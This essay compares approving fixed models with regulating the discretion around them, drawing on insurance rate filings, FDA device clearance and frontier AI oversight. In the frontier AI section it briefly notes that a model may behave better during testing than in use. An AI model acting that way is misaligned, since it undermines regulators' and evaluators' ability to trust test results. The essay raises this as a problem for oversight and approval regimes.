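# Approving the model or regulating the discretion around it: insurance filings, medical devices and frontier AI

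## What a regulator approves and what it leaves open

Governments control some risky products by requiring approval. A company submits a product or a documented method to a regulator and may not sell or use it until the regulator approves it. In the United States, this requirement applies to many medical devices and, in some states, to insurance prices. Lawmakers are now debating how to oversee frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models, which laws usually identify by the computing power used to train them.

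Reviewers can test a device or an insurer's pricing formula because it doesn't change during the review. But people then choose how to use it. An underwriter decides whether a bakery deserves a discount, a doctor decides which patients get the scan, and a company that runs a chatbot writes the instructions that precede every conversation. Much of what people experience depends on those choices, and often no regulator has reviewed them. Policymakers must settle whether to oversee the approved product, the choices around it, the process for changing it, or the combined results.

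### From data to outcome

In a decision system, a model turns data into a score, a rule turns the score into a recommendation, and a person follows the recommendation or departs from it, which leads to an outcome for someone. Pretrial risk assessment in American criminal courts has all of these steps. The model uses records of past defendants to estimate how likely a new defendant is to miss a court date. Thresholds sort the scores into low, medium and high risk, and a judge who sees the result releases the defendant, sets bail or orders detention.

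Selbst, boyd and colleagues (2019) argue in *Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems* that a guarantee about a model's recommendations may not hold for the decisions people make with them. A vendor might guarantee that racial disparity in treatment will not exceed some figure if a court uses certain thresholds. But a judge who follows the recommendations only some of the time has in effect moved the thresholds, so the real disparity can exceed that figure. If she departs from the recommendations more readily in some kinds of case than in others, the guarantee may be meaningless. The argument is conceptual, so it establishes that such a guarantee can fail, but finding out how often it does requires data on real judges.

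Approval usually stops partway along the chain. In insurance, regulators focus on the rate filing, the documents an insurer uses to justify its prices, including any predictive model behind them. *Rate Filing Methods for Property/Casualty Insurance, Workers' Compensation, Title* (2025), from the National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC), which brings together the US state regulators, lists the states' methods. California requires prior approval, but a filing takes effect by default if the regulator does not act within 60 days. Arkansas exempts large commercial risks from filing if the insurer does not price them by a manual, plan or schedule, so the regulator approves no part of the chain for those customers.

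In medicine, federal device law in the United States regulates manufacturers but does not stop doctors from choosing unapproved uses. Under the section of the United States Code headed *Practice of medicine* (2024), it does not limit a practitioner's authority to use any legally marketed device on a patient for any condition. The regulator keeps its powers over sale, distribution and labelling, and manufacturers still may not promote unapproved uses.

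The filed artifact is the fixed, documented thing that a regulator reviews. The discretionary layer is every choice about using the artifact that its owner or user may make or change without new approval. The boundary between them depends on who can change what, and has little to do with whether a human or a computer does the work. For example, a threshold in a settings file belongs to the discretionary layer if the company may edit it without telling anyone. A filed rule can still leave room for discretion. *Rating plan rules and standards*, in the New York Codes, Rules and Regulations, allows an insurer to file a range of credits and charges and leave the exact figure to the underwriter's "informed judgment". The range is then part of the artifact, and the figure is part of the discretionary layer.

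### Two similar shops, two prices

In a hypothetical case, an insurer files a pricing model for small shops, and the state approves it. Two hardware stores with similar sales, buildings and claims histories apply, and the model prices each at $1,000 a year. The insurer's plan also lets an underwriter raise or lower any price by up to 25%. The underwriter gives the first store the full discount and the second the full surcharge, so the first pays $750 and the second pays $1,250. The second store pays 1.67 times as much as the first, although the approved model gave both the same price.

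A band of b either way lets the prices of two identical risks differ by a factor of up to (1 + b)/(1 − b). This factor is 1.35 at 15%, 1.67 at 25% and 2.33 at 40%. The *Schedule rating plan rules* in Washington State's Administrative Code set 25%, the figure used in the example, as the ceiling for schedule rating, which adjusts a commercial premium for features of the particular business.

An audit of the model would not reveal any of this. Rerunning the model gives $1,000 both times, and the premiums add up to $2,000, the same total as the filed prices, because the credit and the charge cancel out. An examiner would find the gap only by comparing the two final prices or reading the underwriter's notes.

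The gap may also be justified. For example, if the first store has installed sprinklers and the model has no variable for them, $750 is a better price than the model's $1,000. So the arithmetic measures how much discretion the underwriter has, but doesn't show whether she used it well.

### Standing rules and judgment in single cases

The same insurer could also arrive at these two prices without any underwriter using judgment. Suppose, in the same invented example, that head office sends a memo telling underwriters to give the full credit to any store that a favoured broker brings in and apply the full charge to all the others. The prices are again $750 and $1,250, but they now come from a standing rule that nobody filed.

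Lawyers have long distinguished discretion to write rules from discretion to decide cases. Schneider (1992) drew this distinction in *Discretion and Rules*, but warned of a large blurred area in which judges create rules while deciding cases. Underwriters also create rules this way. An underwriter who has refused a credit to every roofing firm for five years has a rule about roofing firms, even if she never wrote it down.

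Automation tends to move discretion from individual cases to standing rules. Bovens and Zouridis (2002) traced this shift in Dutch student grants and traffic fines in *From Street-Level to System-Level Bureaucracies*. Grant officers once had enormous leeway. They might give a girl less than a boy because she could sew her own clothes, and a department head who saw a student arrive by car occasionally concluded that the student could pay for his own education. By the early 1980s, officers did little more than accept or reject the computer's proposals. After a new law in 1986, clerks typed in the forms and the computer determined the grants.

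The official at the window had lost his power, but somebody still had to turn the statute into software, interpret its vague terms and choose which definitions to use. Bovens and Zouridis argued that discretion had passed to the system designers and legal staff who did this work. The administrative court later rejected one of the choices these staff made, about how to code travel expenses. Because designers in effect draft rules, Bovens and Zouridis saw a problem of political control and accountability more than of legality in individual cases. They limited their claim to large agencies that process thousands of files under a legal framework, and left open whether teaching, nursing or policing would change in the same way.

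When an official uses discretion badly in a single case, the mistake harms only that person, but such mistakes are scattered and hard to reconstruct afterwards. A bad standing rule affects everyone it covers at once. It is usually written down, so it is much easier to inspect, provided someone outside the company has the right to ask for it.

### Weights, system prompts and the deployed configuration

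Most of the argument about AI relies on three terms: weights, system prompt and deployed configuration. The weights are the billions of numbers, set during training, that determine how a model turns text into a reply. They are the natural candidate for a filed artifact because they can stay the same for months and anyone who holds them can copy them exactly. The system prompt is a set of standing instructions, written in ordinary text, that the developer or a business building on the model places ahead of the user's messages. Changing it takes minutes and doesn't alter the weights. The deployed configuration is the whole system that users interact with. It includes the weights, the system prompt, filters that block some requests or answers, routing that sends a request to one model or another, tools such as web search, and various settings.

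A system prompt is a form of discretion, much like a head-office memo. It is a written instruction that applies across conversations, and a regulator could read it, but its owner can change it at will. Anthropic's *System prompts* page illustrates current practice at one developer. The company's Claude apps start every conversation with a system prompt, partly to supply current information and partly to encourage certain behaviours, and the company updates it periodically. The updates do not reach the API, which other firms' software uses to access the same models, so an evaluator who tested Claude through the API would have tested it without the app's latest standing instructions. For current models, Anthropic publishes one version of the core prompt, used in some chats with web search off, but not the other versions.

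Developers have already had to reverse prompt edits that went wrong. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) surveys earlier work and concludes that the deployment configuration can causally affect safety outcomes. One study it cites ran 750 tasks with embodied agents and found that the agent's architecture affected safety more than the choice of underlying model did.

Official definitions do not always take the configuration into account. A glossary from the NTIA, the US telecommunications and information agency, classifies a model as "dual-use" if it could, for instance, substantially help non-experts make biological weapons, even when the developer supplies safeguards against that use. This is sensible if users can remove the safeguards, but it also means that the classification does not depend on how well the safeguards work.

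The weights themselves reflect a good deal of judgment. In a common form of training, annotators (people or other models) pick the better of two answers, and the developer trains the model towards their picks. Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues (2025), in *AI Alignment at Your Discretion*, compare these annotators to judges who must weigh conflicting principles. When a tired and worried user asks for medical advice, an annotator who puts accuracy first will prefer a different reply from one who puts calming the user first. In two safety-training datasets, the researchers found that annotators had excessive latitude and frequently used it arbitrarily. The annotators' discretion ends before the weights are final, so anyone who tests the weights also tests its consequences. Whoever writes the system prompt, however, exercises discretion after that point and can keep doing so indefinitely.

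### Davis on controlling discretion

The usual vocabulary for controlling choices like these comes from Kenneth Culp Davis's *Discretionary Justice* (1969). Davis, an administrative lawyer at the University of Chicago, held that an official has discretion whenever the effective limits on his power leave him a choice, including the choice to do nothing. He thought the worst injustice to individuals happens where rules give little or no guidance, in the daily work of police, prosecutors, parole boards and welfare offices. In his view, formal hearings and court review do little about it. He proposed abolishing unnecessary discretion and confining, structuring and checking the rest.

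Confining discretion means setting limits on it, which Davis wanted agencies to do mainly by making rules. Structuring it means governing how the official chooses within those limits, chiefly through openness: published policies, stated reasons and like treatment of like cases. Checking it means having someone else review the decision, such as a supervisor, a review board or a court. In the hardware-store example, the 25% limit confines the underwriter's discretion. A list of acceptable grounds, with a duty to record which one applied, would structure her choice, and a colleague who reread her files would check it. These terms also apply fairly well to system prompts. A developer could confine its staff's discretion by fixing which protections no prompt may switch off, structure their choices by publishing the prompts, and submit to a check by letting an outsider read every version.

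Remington's 1969 review, also titled *Discretionary Justice*, applied the scheme to policing in Madison, Wisconsin. In 1961 the city's police chief had announced that officers would enforce the youth curfew only when they had reason to doubt that a young person was out for a legitimate purpose. A local newspaper called this the road to anarchy. Remington thought the chief deserved praise for stating his policy where people could argue with it. In 1969 the police let students hold one street dance, then tried to prevent another on West Mifflin Street, and a three-day riot followed. Nobody ever made clear who had decided to prevent the second dance, or whether anyone had. Remington said he could not identify the cause of the riot, but he suspected the unexplained difference in treatment.

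Davis wanted to limit discretion to "the optimum degree for each power in each set of circumstances", not eliminate it. The sociologist Albert Reiss (1970) complained in *Culp: Discretionary Justice* that Davis never explains how to find that optimum and offers no before-and-after evidence that his reforms reduce injustice. Reiss also doubted that rules always reduce discretion, since an official with more rules has more to choose among.

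His most useful objection here is that Davis looked at justice to individual parties rather than groups. It is often far easier to show that an employer discriminates than to show exactly how. Similarly, ten thousand policies might prove a great deal about an underwriter, even though one pair of hardware stores proves little.

Agencies and courts nevertheless adopted parts of the programme. Havighurst (1972), in his *Foreword* to a symposium on the book, credited Davis with much of the impetus behind reforms that the Administrative Conference of the United States had urged on several agencies. He also agreed with Davis that law imposed from outside an agency cannot right every wrong. Both men had public officials in mind. An insurer or an AI developer designs its discretionary layer partly for profit and has to explain it to outsiders only where the law requires it, so checks on its discretion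 are less likely to arise unprompted.

Davis's scheme does not settle which link in the chain a regulator should regulate, and there are four competing answers. The first is to approve a fixed model, because a test result holds only while the model stays the same. The second is to regulate the rules and judgments around the model, which accounted for the whole difference between the two hardware stores. The third is for the regulator and the company to agree in advance which later changes need no new submission. The fourth is to judge the whole system by its results, whichever link produced them.

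## The case for approving a fixed model

Supporters of approval want a company to submit a model and leave it unchanged until the next submission, so that the regulator's findings stay valid.

The case for approving a fixed model is strongest where harm is hard to undo. The regulator reviews the model before anyone pays a premium or is scanned, and can refuse permission without first having to find people the model has hurt. The company has to file its evidence, which officials can reread years later. Because the approved version doesn't change, an examiner can also compare it with whatever the company is using now. An underwriter who uses discretion to give one hardware store a discount and another a surcharge leaves no such baseline, except perhaps a few notes.

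American insurance regulators have reviewed prices this way for decades, and their files are good evidence of what approving a model can catch.

### Rate filings and the three-part test

States differ mainly in when the regulator can object. Under prior approval, the insurer must wait for approval or, as in California, for the regulator's deadline to pass. Under file-and-use, the insurer files first and may then charge the new rate, in some states after a waiting period. Under use-and-file, it may start charging the new rate and file afterwards. NAIC's chart of state methods also includes flex rating, in which only changes above a set percentage need prior approval. The argument for review before harm occurs applies in full only to prior approval. A use-and-file regulator may get the same documents, but reads them after customers have started paying the new rate.

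Whatever the timing, state laws typically require that rates not be excessive, inadequate or unfairly discriminatory. An excessive rate is too high for the coverage provided. An inadequate rate is too low to pay the expected claims, so customers pay less but the insurer may fail. A rate is unfairly discriminatory if people with similar expected costs pay different prices. Insurers are therefore allowed, and expected, to charge a driver with three crashes more than a careful driver.

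Because insurers file state by state, the record can also help with broader disputes, such as whether homeowners in states with few hurricanes pay for hurricanes elsewhere, as some critics suspect. *U.S. Homeowners Insurance Rate Regulation* (2026), a draft white paper from the state regulators' association, NAIC, rejects this, arguing that insurers design rates, and regulators review them, to reflect the expected future cost of risk in each state. According to a summary by NAMIC (2026), the trade association for mutual insurers, reviewers examine catastrophe provisions, expenses and reinsurance costs separately for each state. The regulators are judging their own system, so their conclusion needs outside checking, which the filings make possible.

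### A rating formula with numbers

Most of the predictive models in personal car and home insurance are generalized linear models, or GLMs. NAIC's *Regulatory Review of Predictive Models* (2020), a white paper written to guide state reviewers, is built around them. A GLM has a target Y, such as the claims cost of one insured car in one year, and a weighted sum of the customer's characteristics:

η = β₀ + β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ + …

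A link function g connects the two, so the expected value of Y is g⁻¹(η). If g is the logarithm, the expected cost is e^η, and the sum in the exponent becomes a product. Each characteristic then multiplies the price by its own factor, which actuaries call a relativity.

Suppose, in an invented plan, that the base rate is $500 for six months. The relativities are 1.60 for a driver under 25, 1.20 for the driver's territory and 0.90 for insuring a second car. The premium is

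$500 × 1.60 × 1.20 × 0.90 = $864.

The 1.60 comes from a coefficient of 0.47, because e^0.47 is about 1.60. Anyone with the filed manual can repeat the multiplication and see whether a customer's bill matches.

The insurer can file a different number from the one its model produces. Say the current relativity for young drivers is 1.40, the model indicates 1.60, and the company files 1.45 to avoid losing customers. The premium is then $783, lower than it would be at 1.60. Someone at the company chose 1.45 rather than deriving it statistically, but the filing shows that choice next to the 1.60. The NAIC advises reviewers to compare the current, indicated and selected relativities for every variable and to ask for support for each adjustment. A move from 1.40 to 1.30 would need an explanation because it goes away from the model's estimate, while a move to 1.45 at least goes toward it.

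### What a reviewer asks

The white paper's questions about GLMs fill about thirty pages. NAIC ranks them in four levels, from information a reviewer needs before starting to details worth requesting only if there are serious concerns. It estimates that insurers should already have more than half of the answers in their documentation.

Many of the reviewer's questions are about the data, including where it came from, how the company treated missing values and extreme losses, and whether it suits the state. A model built on national data may include hurricane losses that should not affect rates in an inland state. If the insurer buys a credit score or a storm model, the reviewer should examine that sub-model too, and check that the same losses are not counted twice. A GLM treats its data as fully credible, even when there is little of it. It produces a point estimate for a category with forty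 drivers just as it does for one with forty thousand, and only the standard error shows that the estimate for the smaller category is less reliable.

For each variable, the reviewer wants a plain-language definition and a rational explanation of why it should raise or lower claims. The reviewer can also ask which variables the company tried and dropped, to check for data dredging, the practice of running many tests and reporting the ones that worked. A p-value is the probability of seeing a pattern at least as strong as the one observed if the variable had no real effect. NAIC gives the example of an insurer that tests 1,000 similar variables and keeps the one with the lowest p-value, 0.001. If all 1,000 variables were useless, about one would have a p-value that low by chance.

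The company should next show that the model fits, meaning that it predicts claims in data not used to build it. Reviewers should question variables with p-values above 5%, though the NAIC accepts that business judgment can sometimes justify keeping them. Approval also involves judgment by the regulator. In an account of an actuaries' conference reposted by United Policyholders, a consumer group, Jim Weiss of the insurance data firm ISO said there was no universal metric for an ideal model and compared the process to judging figure skating.

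Finally, the reviewer checks how many existing policyholders will see their premiums jump, and by how much, and whether the printed manual matches the model's output. NAIC would like regulators to be able to recalculate the price of an individual policy, and the whole case for a fixed model rests on that comparison. It concedes that this may not be feasible where the price uses credit records or driving data from a device in the car, because the regulator can see the resulting score but can't readily get the inputs.

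States do not have to follow these guidelines, and many insurance departments have no actuary on staff, so the NAIC has employed its own reviewers to help. According to a June 2025 draft of their manual (NAIC, 2025), the reviewers write technical reports and store them in a database that participating regulators share. They do not recommend accepting or rejecting a model, and they do not separately analyze whether it has a disparate impact, meaning a heavier effect on one protected group. They concentrate on the 20 largest insurance groups and on vendors active in ten or more states, and they accept at most two new models per state in a month. A small insurer with an ordinary model will probably get only the scrutiny its own state can provide.

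### The Allstate filing in Maryland

In 2013 Allstate, a large American insurer, asked Maryland to approve a new way of pricing its car policies. It had built a better risk model, which indicated that more than half of its customers in the state were paying too much and others far too little. Switching everyone at once would have raised some premiums enormously, so Allstate proposed an intermediate step called Complementary Group Rating. Every policyholder received a personal factor, between 0.1066 and 9.3823, that moved their old premium part of the way toward the new one. The table of factors was 1,101 pages long. Allstate based the factors partly on "retention models", which estimate how likely a customer is to stay after a price change.

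Maryland's regulators asked Allstate for more information, and the company sent thousands of pages, including each policy's current price, the price the new risk model indicated and the proposed price. Years later, the news organisation The Markup and the magazine Consumer Reports found the filing in the state's public database. The Markup's *How We Analyzed Allstate’s Car Insurance Algorithm* (2020) describes their analysis of 92,722 policies.

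The reporters found that the enormous table came close to following a simple rule. Customers due a reduction would have received almost nothing. The median gap between what they paid and what the risk model indicated was $150.04, but the median proposed discount was $1.92. Most customers due an increase would have paid up to 5% more. But 1,831 people, about 2% of the total, faced rises of between 9.5% and 20%, all of whom were already paying at least $1,883.97 for six months. The reporters then trained a decision tree, which sorts cases with a few yes-or-no questions, on 80% of the policies. With three levels of questions, it put 99.69% of the remaining policies in the correct group.

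Two 32-year-old men in Prince George's County show the effect. One paid $2,617.42 and the other $814.48, and their premiums would have had to rise by nearly the same percentage, 21.7% and 21.8% respectively, to reach their risk-based prices. Allstate proposed to raise the first man's premium by 20%, or $522.45, and the second man's by 4.8%, or $39.17.

Large increases fell disproportionately on people aged 41 to 62, on men, and on residents of areas where at least three-quarters of people were not white. The last finding uses neighbourhood as a stand-in for race because the filing did not record race. The analysis reconstructs the pattern of prices but does not show what anyone at Allstate intended. The company said it wanted to keep customers from leaving after a sudden rise.

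The Markup's *Suckers List* (2020) recounts that Maryland disapproved the filing in May 2014 because Allstate was failing to limit increases equally for customers with similar risks. The regulator did not need the decision tree to reach that decision, and the plan never took effect there. In 2020 Allstate declined to answer detailed questions about the analysis and raised no specific objection to the statistics. It said that its rating plans complied with the law and that the Maryland proposal aimed to "minimize customer disruption and provide competitive prices". It also called the reporting misleading because the plan "was never used".

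That last point is true, and it favours approval, because the people who would have paid the extra 20% never had to sue to get it back. An argument Allstate had made to regulators some years earlier also favours approval. It defended the method as "uniform, mathematical rigor" in place of an "ad hoc, judgmental practice". If that description is right, the company had put into a filing what its staff used to decide by judgment. Once it was filed, outsiders could see that two men with the same indicated increase would pay very different actual increases.

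The record from other states is less encouraging. The Markup found at least ten where Allstate's current plans mentioned a retention model, but could not tell whether those models worked like Maryland's, because only Maryland had demanded customer-level data. New Mexico had approved its Allstate filing without review, as it normally did, and its officials did not know whether it contained a retention model. "Heck, we don't even know half the models' names," said Louisiana's chief insurance actuary. Allstate told Louisiana in 2015 that no state had disapproved the method, and described the Maryland plan as "withdrawn", as Maryland's own database did. Filing allowed regulators to ask how prices would change across existing customers, but they still had to think to ask. In its 2020 white paper, the NAIC suggests that reviewers obtain the distribution of those changes, and warns that efforts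 to soften increases can weaken the link between premium and risk.

### Delay, secrecy and the industry's objections

Insurers' first complaint is about delay. The Insurance Research Council, an industry research body, reports that in personal car insurance the average wait from request to approval grew from 39 days to 54. The share of filings in which the insurer got a smaller change than it requested rose from 17% to 27%. *Rate Regulation in Homeowners Insurance*, also from the Council, reports that this share rose by 10.5 percentage points in homeowners insurance, while the number of filings grew by 3.3% a year between 2018 and 2024.

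A 54-day wait costs the insurer money when repair bills are rising, because it goes on selling at the old price. But the figures are averages over all rate filings, so they don't isolate the time that reviewers spend on models. Regulators may also have taken longer because insurers were asking for more. Nor do the figures show whether a reduced request reflects interference or a regulator doing its job.

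NAIC has tried to shorten the wait. In its draft manual, it reserves at least four review slots a month for states that must answer quickly, often within 30 days, and tells states to collect complete documentation before they ask for help. NAMIC reports that regulators' training sessions in 2026 covered NAIC's work on using AI to review pricing GLMs. If AI can do routine checks, such as reproducing a premium or looking for double-counted losses, the delay may become a weaker objection, though an official would still have to decide what counts as unfair.

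Trade secrecy is harder to fix. Insurers sometimes file the details of their algorithms in confidential exhibits, and only regulators can see NAIC's technical reports. When The Markup asked Georgia why it had found an Allstate filing discriminatory, the official responsible said the law required him to protect the data. Maryland's denial letter was missing from the public record, and reporters had to request it twice because the state first told them it did not exist. Secrecy doesn't stop the regulator from reviewing a filing, but it keeps journalists, academics and rival actuaries from providing a second review. Where the regulator approves filings without reading them, an outside review may be the only one. In Maryland, outsiders did review the decision six years later, and they confirmed it.

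In March 2020, NAMIC's *The State Rating Statutes and Constitutional Policymaking* made the industry's legal case against the draft white paper. It objected to asking insurers to go beyond correlation and explain how each variable causes losses, and argued that courts judge a rating factor by how accurately it predicts claims. It also objected that searching for proxies (variables that stand in for a forbidden one such as race) would bring in a disparate-impact standard that legislatures had not enacted. On this view, regulators were using a white paper to make law without the rulemaking procedure that state statutes require.

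The free-market R Street Institute's *R Street Comments on CASTF Predictive Model White Paper* (2019) also argued that insurance markets were already competitive, and that the regulators wanted insurers to justify every assumption but offered no evidence that "unprecedented information requests" would help consumers.

NAIC softened its position in the final version, which describes proof of causation as "neither practical nor expected" and asks only for a rational explanation, with closer scrutiny if the company has none. R Street Institute's *CAS Task Force Draft White Paper, Exposed 6-12-2020* (2020) had already welcomed several changes in the revised draft. NAMIC's point about authority still has force, because a reviewer who delays a filing until the insurer explains the causes is applying a standard that may not be in the statute. R Street was also right that nobody had measured the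 benefit, and a single example like the Allstate case can't supply that measurement.

The industry's case undermines itself, though, if it is used as an argument against looking at models at all. Lindsey Klarkowski of NAMIC, quoted in InsuranceNewsNet's *NAMIC*, describes insurance as a product "where the rate must be matched to risk". Allstate's proposal failed in Maryland on that principle. A regulator can't tell whether price follows risk without seeing both.

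### Clearing a medical device

Medical devices raise the same issue with higher stakes. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) offers three main routes to market, which require different amounts of evidence.

Premarket approval is for the riskiest devices, such as implanted defibrillators. The maker must give reasonable assurance that the device is safe and effective, usually with clinical trials. De Novo classification is for low- or moderate-risk devices with nothing similar on the market. The FDA decides what controls the device needs, and makers of later devices can use it as a point of comparison. The most common of the three is 510(k) clearance, which requires the maker to show that its device is substantially equivalent to a "predicate", a device already legally on the market. The new device must have the same intended use as the predicate. If its technology differs, the differences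 must not raise new kinds of safety questions, and the data must show that it is as safe and effective as the predicate.

The FDA reviews a device together with its intended use, which is the purpose the maker offers it for. In 2018, for example, it granted De Novo authorisation to IDx-DR, a retinal screening system that looks for diabetic eye disease without a specialist reading the images. The authorisation covered adults with diabetes who had no earlier diagnosis of retinopathy, and images from a particular camera. The maker had tested the system on 900 patients at ten primary care sites, where it caught about 87% of significant cases. That figure can describe one piece of software used for one purpose because the model is fixed. Doctors may still use a marketed device in other ways, and the FDA may approve some later changes in advance, but a major change of intended use needs a new submission.

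The FDA's public list of AI-enabled devices passed 1,200 entries in mid-2025. The great majority were cleared through the 510(k) pathway, and about three-quarters were for radiology. Few had evidence like IDx-DR's. *Not All AI Health Tools with Regulatory Authorization Are Clinically Validated* (Chouffani El Fassi et al., 2024) examined 521 authorisations and found no published clinical validation for 226 of them (43%) and a randomised trial for only 22.

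In *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, Lee, Patel and colleagues (2025) found that 60 of 950 authorised devices had been recalled, 182 times in total, and that about 43% of the recalls came within a year of authorisation. A recall can be anything from a software patch to removal from the market, so a recalled device was not necessarily dangerous. The 6% recall rate may also understate how many devices have faults, since faults can go unnoticed in software that nobody is checking. The early timing is more informative, because faults that appear within months were probably there when the FDA looked, and better testing might have found some of them.

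So the device evidence supports approval with demanding standards more than it supports approval in general. A company can get FDA clearance after running a prospective study, or after comparing its software with an older product on stored images, and a hospital that sees only the word "cleared" can't tell which the company did.

### Drift from one comparison to the next

Another weakness of substantial equivalence is that small losses can accumulate over a chain of comparisons. In a hypothetical line of diagnostic devices, the first detects 95% of cases, and each new version detects 98% as many as the one before. Each version loses about two percentage points, which a small study could easily miss. The tenth new version detects 0.95 × 0.98¹⁰ of cases, or about 78%. No reviewer sees a large drop, because each compares a new version only with the one before it and not with the original device.

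A product's design can drift as well as its quality. *The 510(k) Ancestry of a Metal-on-Metal Hip* (Ardaugh, Graves and Redberg, 2013) traces the earlier devices behind a metal hip implant that DePuy withdrew worldwide in 2010 after many patients needed repeat surgery. The implant's ancestry included 95 devices over more than five decades. Each of its parts resembled something earlier, but no earlier device quite matched the whole hip, and DePuy never had to run a clinical study of the new combination.

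This is a single case, and the researchers chose it because it went wrong. Comparing a new device with an older one is often sensible, and the new one is frequently better. The FDA can also ask for clinical data in a 510(k) submission. But the case shows that a series of fixed artifacts, each of them reviewed, can end in one that no reviewer would have approved in a single step.

Insurance reviewers face a milder form of the problem. NAIC tells them that earlier approval of a sub-model may reduce their work but does not guarantee approval now, since later claims data may have contradicted the model. This suggests that the remedy for devices is to periodically compare the new version with actual results or a fixed reference standard, as well as with the previous version. Doing so costs more and gives up some of the speed that makes 510(k) attractive.

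### Approval for frontier models

Frontier models suit approval better than hip implants do in one respect, because a short cryptographic fingerprint is enough to tell whether two copies of a model's weights are identical. A regulator that kept the fingerprint of the approved weights and had access to a company's servers could check whether the company was running the same ones, a more exact check than any insurance examiner has.

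In *An FDA for AI?*, Carpenter and Ezell (2024) consider whether the rest of the system would carry over. They define approval regulation as a regime in which a firm must run tests before taking a further step, such as releasing a product, and a regulator uses the results to decide whether to allow it. The testing and the veto strengthen each other. A regulator probably sets a higher bar for release than the firm would, so the firm tests more than it otherwise would and follows the regulator's methods more closely. Most of the cost comes from the tests rather than the decision.

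Requiring approval also gives companies a lasting incentive to keep the regulator's goodwill. Drug companies earn most from their newest medicines, so they will need that goodwill again. AI developers also depend on releasing new models, so the same incentive should apply to them, at least while they expect the regulator to still exist when they seek their next approval.

Carpenter and Ezell then explain why this works in medicine. The regulator can identify the product, a particular molecule or device. It knows which firms make such products and can see when they run trials. Reviewers also know most of what could go wrong. For example, they have established ways to measure liver damage and enough patients to estimate how often it happens. Selling an unapproved drug is difficult because the seller has to get past insurers, pharmacies and doctors.

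Frontier AI meets these conditions unevenly. The main developers are well known, and training a large model takes so much computing power that a data centre operator might notice it. But falling costs could let smaller organisations enter the field, and a lab abroad can ignore a domestic veto. Developers are also reluctant to share information, whereas banks supply their regulators with hundreds of indicators every quarter.

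Testing is the weakest point. Nobody has an equivalent of the liver test for catastrophic misuse, and nobody can list all the possible harms or assign a probability to some of them. Testers also tend to study the scenarios they have already imagined. Carpenter and Ezell recall that financial stress tests before 2008 did not include a severe enough fall in house prices. Unlike a molecule, a model may also behave better during a test than in use.

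Medical regulation also falls short of its own model at times. Carpenter and Ezell cite a study of drugs that the FDA approved in 2008. Five years later, companies had fulfilled only 26 of 85 commitments to carry out further studies. Once a product is on sale, the regulator has lost its strongest means of pressure, which is withholding approval. An AI regulator that approved a model early in return for promises of later testing should expect a similar shortfall.

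Carpenter and Ezell stop short of calling approval impossible for AI. They point out that drug regulation took most of a century to develop. A 1906 American law let the government inspect medicines and remove them from sale, but review before sale came only in the 1930s, and proof of effectiveness wasn't required until 1962. Regulators could learn to test AI under lighter rules, such as reporting requirements, before they get the power to block a release. Carpenter and Ezell add the serious caveat that gradual learning works badly if the worst accident comes early and can't be reversed. Review before release would also be most valuable in that situation.

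The first condition, an identifiable product, raises a different problem because further training can change what a model will do, and so can the software around it. A regulator would have to decide which of these changes make a new product. Carpenter and Ezell suggest that a model with properties much like an existing one might not count as new. That would save a great deal of work, but it amounts to substantial equivalence and would allow the same drift.

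The company that deploys a model is often not the one that built it. A deployer can change the risk after the developer has finished testing, by adding its own safeguards and monitoring or leaving them out. Carpenter and Ezell think regulators might therefore want to approve what deployers do as well. But deployers often lack the expertise to test a model thoroughly, and the developer may not give them the access they would need.

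## The case for regulating the rules and judgments around the model

An insurer can stop selling policies in one neighbourhood without changing its approved pricing model. Supporters of regulating the discretion around the model start from examples like this. They want oversight to cover an organisation's standing rules, its staff's training and targets, and the records of what staff decided in individual cases.

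Insurance is a good test of the idea because states already require insurers to file some of these rules, accept others in confidence, and let insurers keep the rest in their own files.

### Who gets a price, and from which company

An underwriting guideline is an insurer's rule on whom to accept, on what terms and in which price tier or affiliated company. A home insurer might refuse any house with a roof more than twenty years old. Such a rule can defeat the purpose of a fair rating model, because applicants the insurer turns away are never offered the model's price.

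In 1995 American Family, a Wisconsin insurer, settled federal claims that it had avoided selling home insurance in Black neighbourhoods of Milwaukee. It agreed to pay about $14.5 million and to drop rules that excluded houses solely because of their age or sale price. A reviewer who checked only its rates would have missed those rules.

Some states do collect guidelines. The Texas Insurance Code requires car and home insurers to file theirs and to refile whenever they change them, but officials may publish only a summary that does not identify the insurer. For other lines of insurance, the Texas department may obtain a copy but must keep it confidential. A Texas official can compare a home insurer's guidelines with its rates, but a journalist can't examine those guidelines the way The Markup examined Allstate's pricing plan. Other states collect guidelines for fewer lines, or see them only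 when an examiner asks for them.

Tiers and affiliates allow an insurer to accept nearly everyone and sort them by price instead of rejecting some. A tier is a price level within one company. Because a driver's tier affects the premium, regulators often treat the sorting rules as part of the rate. New York requires car insurers with several tiers to file the rules they use to assign drivers to them. Since 2017 it has also barred insurers from basing that assignment on a driver's education or occupation, unless they can show that the resulting rates are not unfairly discriminatory.

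Sorting customers among affiliated companies has much the same effect on price. GEICO, as the Supreme Court described in *Safeco v. Burr* (2007), sold car insurance through four companies, two for low-risk drivers, one for moderate risks and one for high risks. A sales representative took a caller's details and obtained his credit score, and GEICO's computer then chose the company and the rate. Even if each company filed an accurate model for its own customers, the caller's price would still depend on which company the computer picked. California's insurance code requires a group to sell drivers with good records the policy of whichever affiliate charges them least. Elsewhere the sorting rule may be another underwriting guideline, which regulators see only if they collect guidelines.

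In commercial lines, an insurer that uses schedule rating files a plan that lists the features an underwriter may consider and caps the total adjustment, but it does not file each credit, or discount. The underwriter normally has to keep the reasons in the customer's file, and an examiner can ask to see them. This discretion can change the insurer's overall price level as well as the difference in price between two hardware stores. If underwriters competing for business give an average credit of 15%, the insurer collects 85 cents for every dollar its approved rates would produce. Rates that were adequate when approved may then become inadequate, even though the insurer has filed no change.

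States collect the least information about claims handling. Many review the wording of policies, but insurers generally do not share their claims manuals, the limits on what each adjuster may pay, or the settings of any software that values injuries. Unfair-claims laws, many of which follow an NAIC model act, instead set standards of conduct, such as forbidding an insurer to refuse a claim without a reasonable investigation. Regulators enforce these laws afterwards, using complaints and claim files, so a customer who pays an approved premium can still have a claim refused under a rule that no regulator has read.

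### Off-label use and alarm thresholds

The federal provision on the practice of medicine leaves doctors free to use a marketed device off-label, meaning for a purpose or a patient outside its authorisation. For example, a doctor could use the IDx-DR eye-screening system on someone already diagnosed with retinopathy, although the detection rate measured in testing may not apply to that patient.

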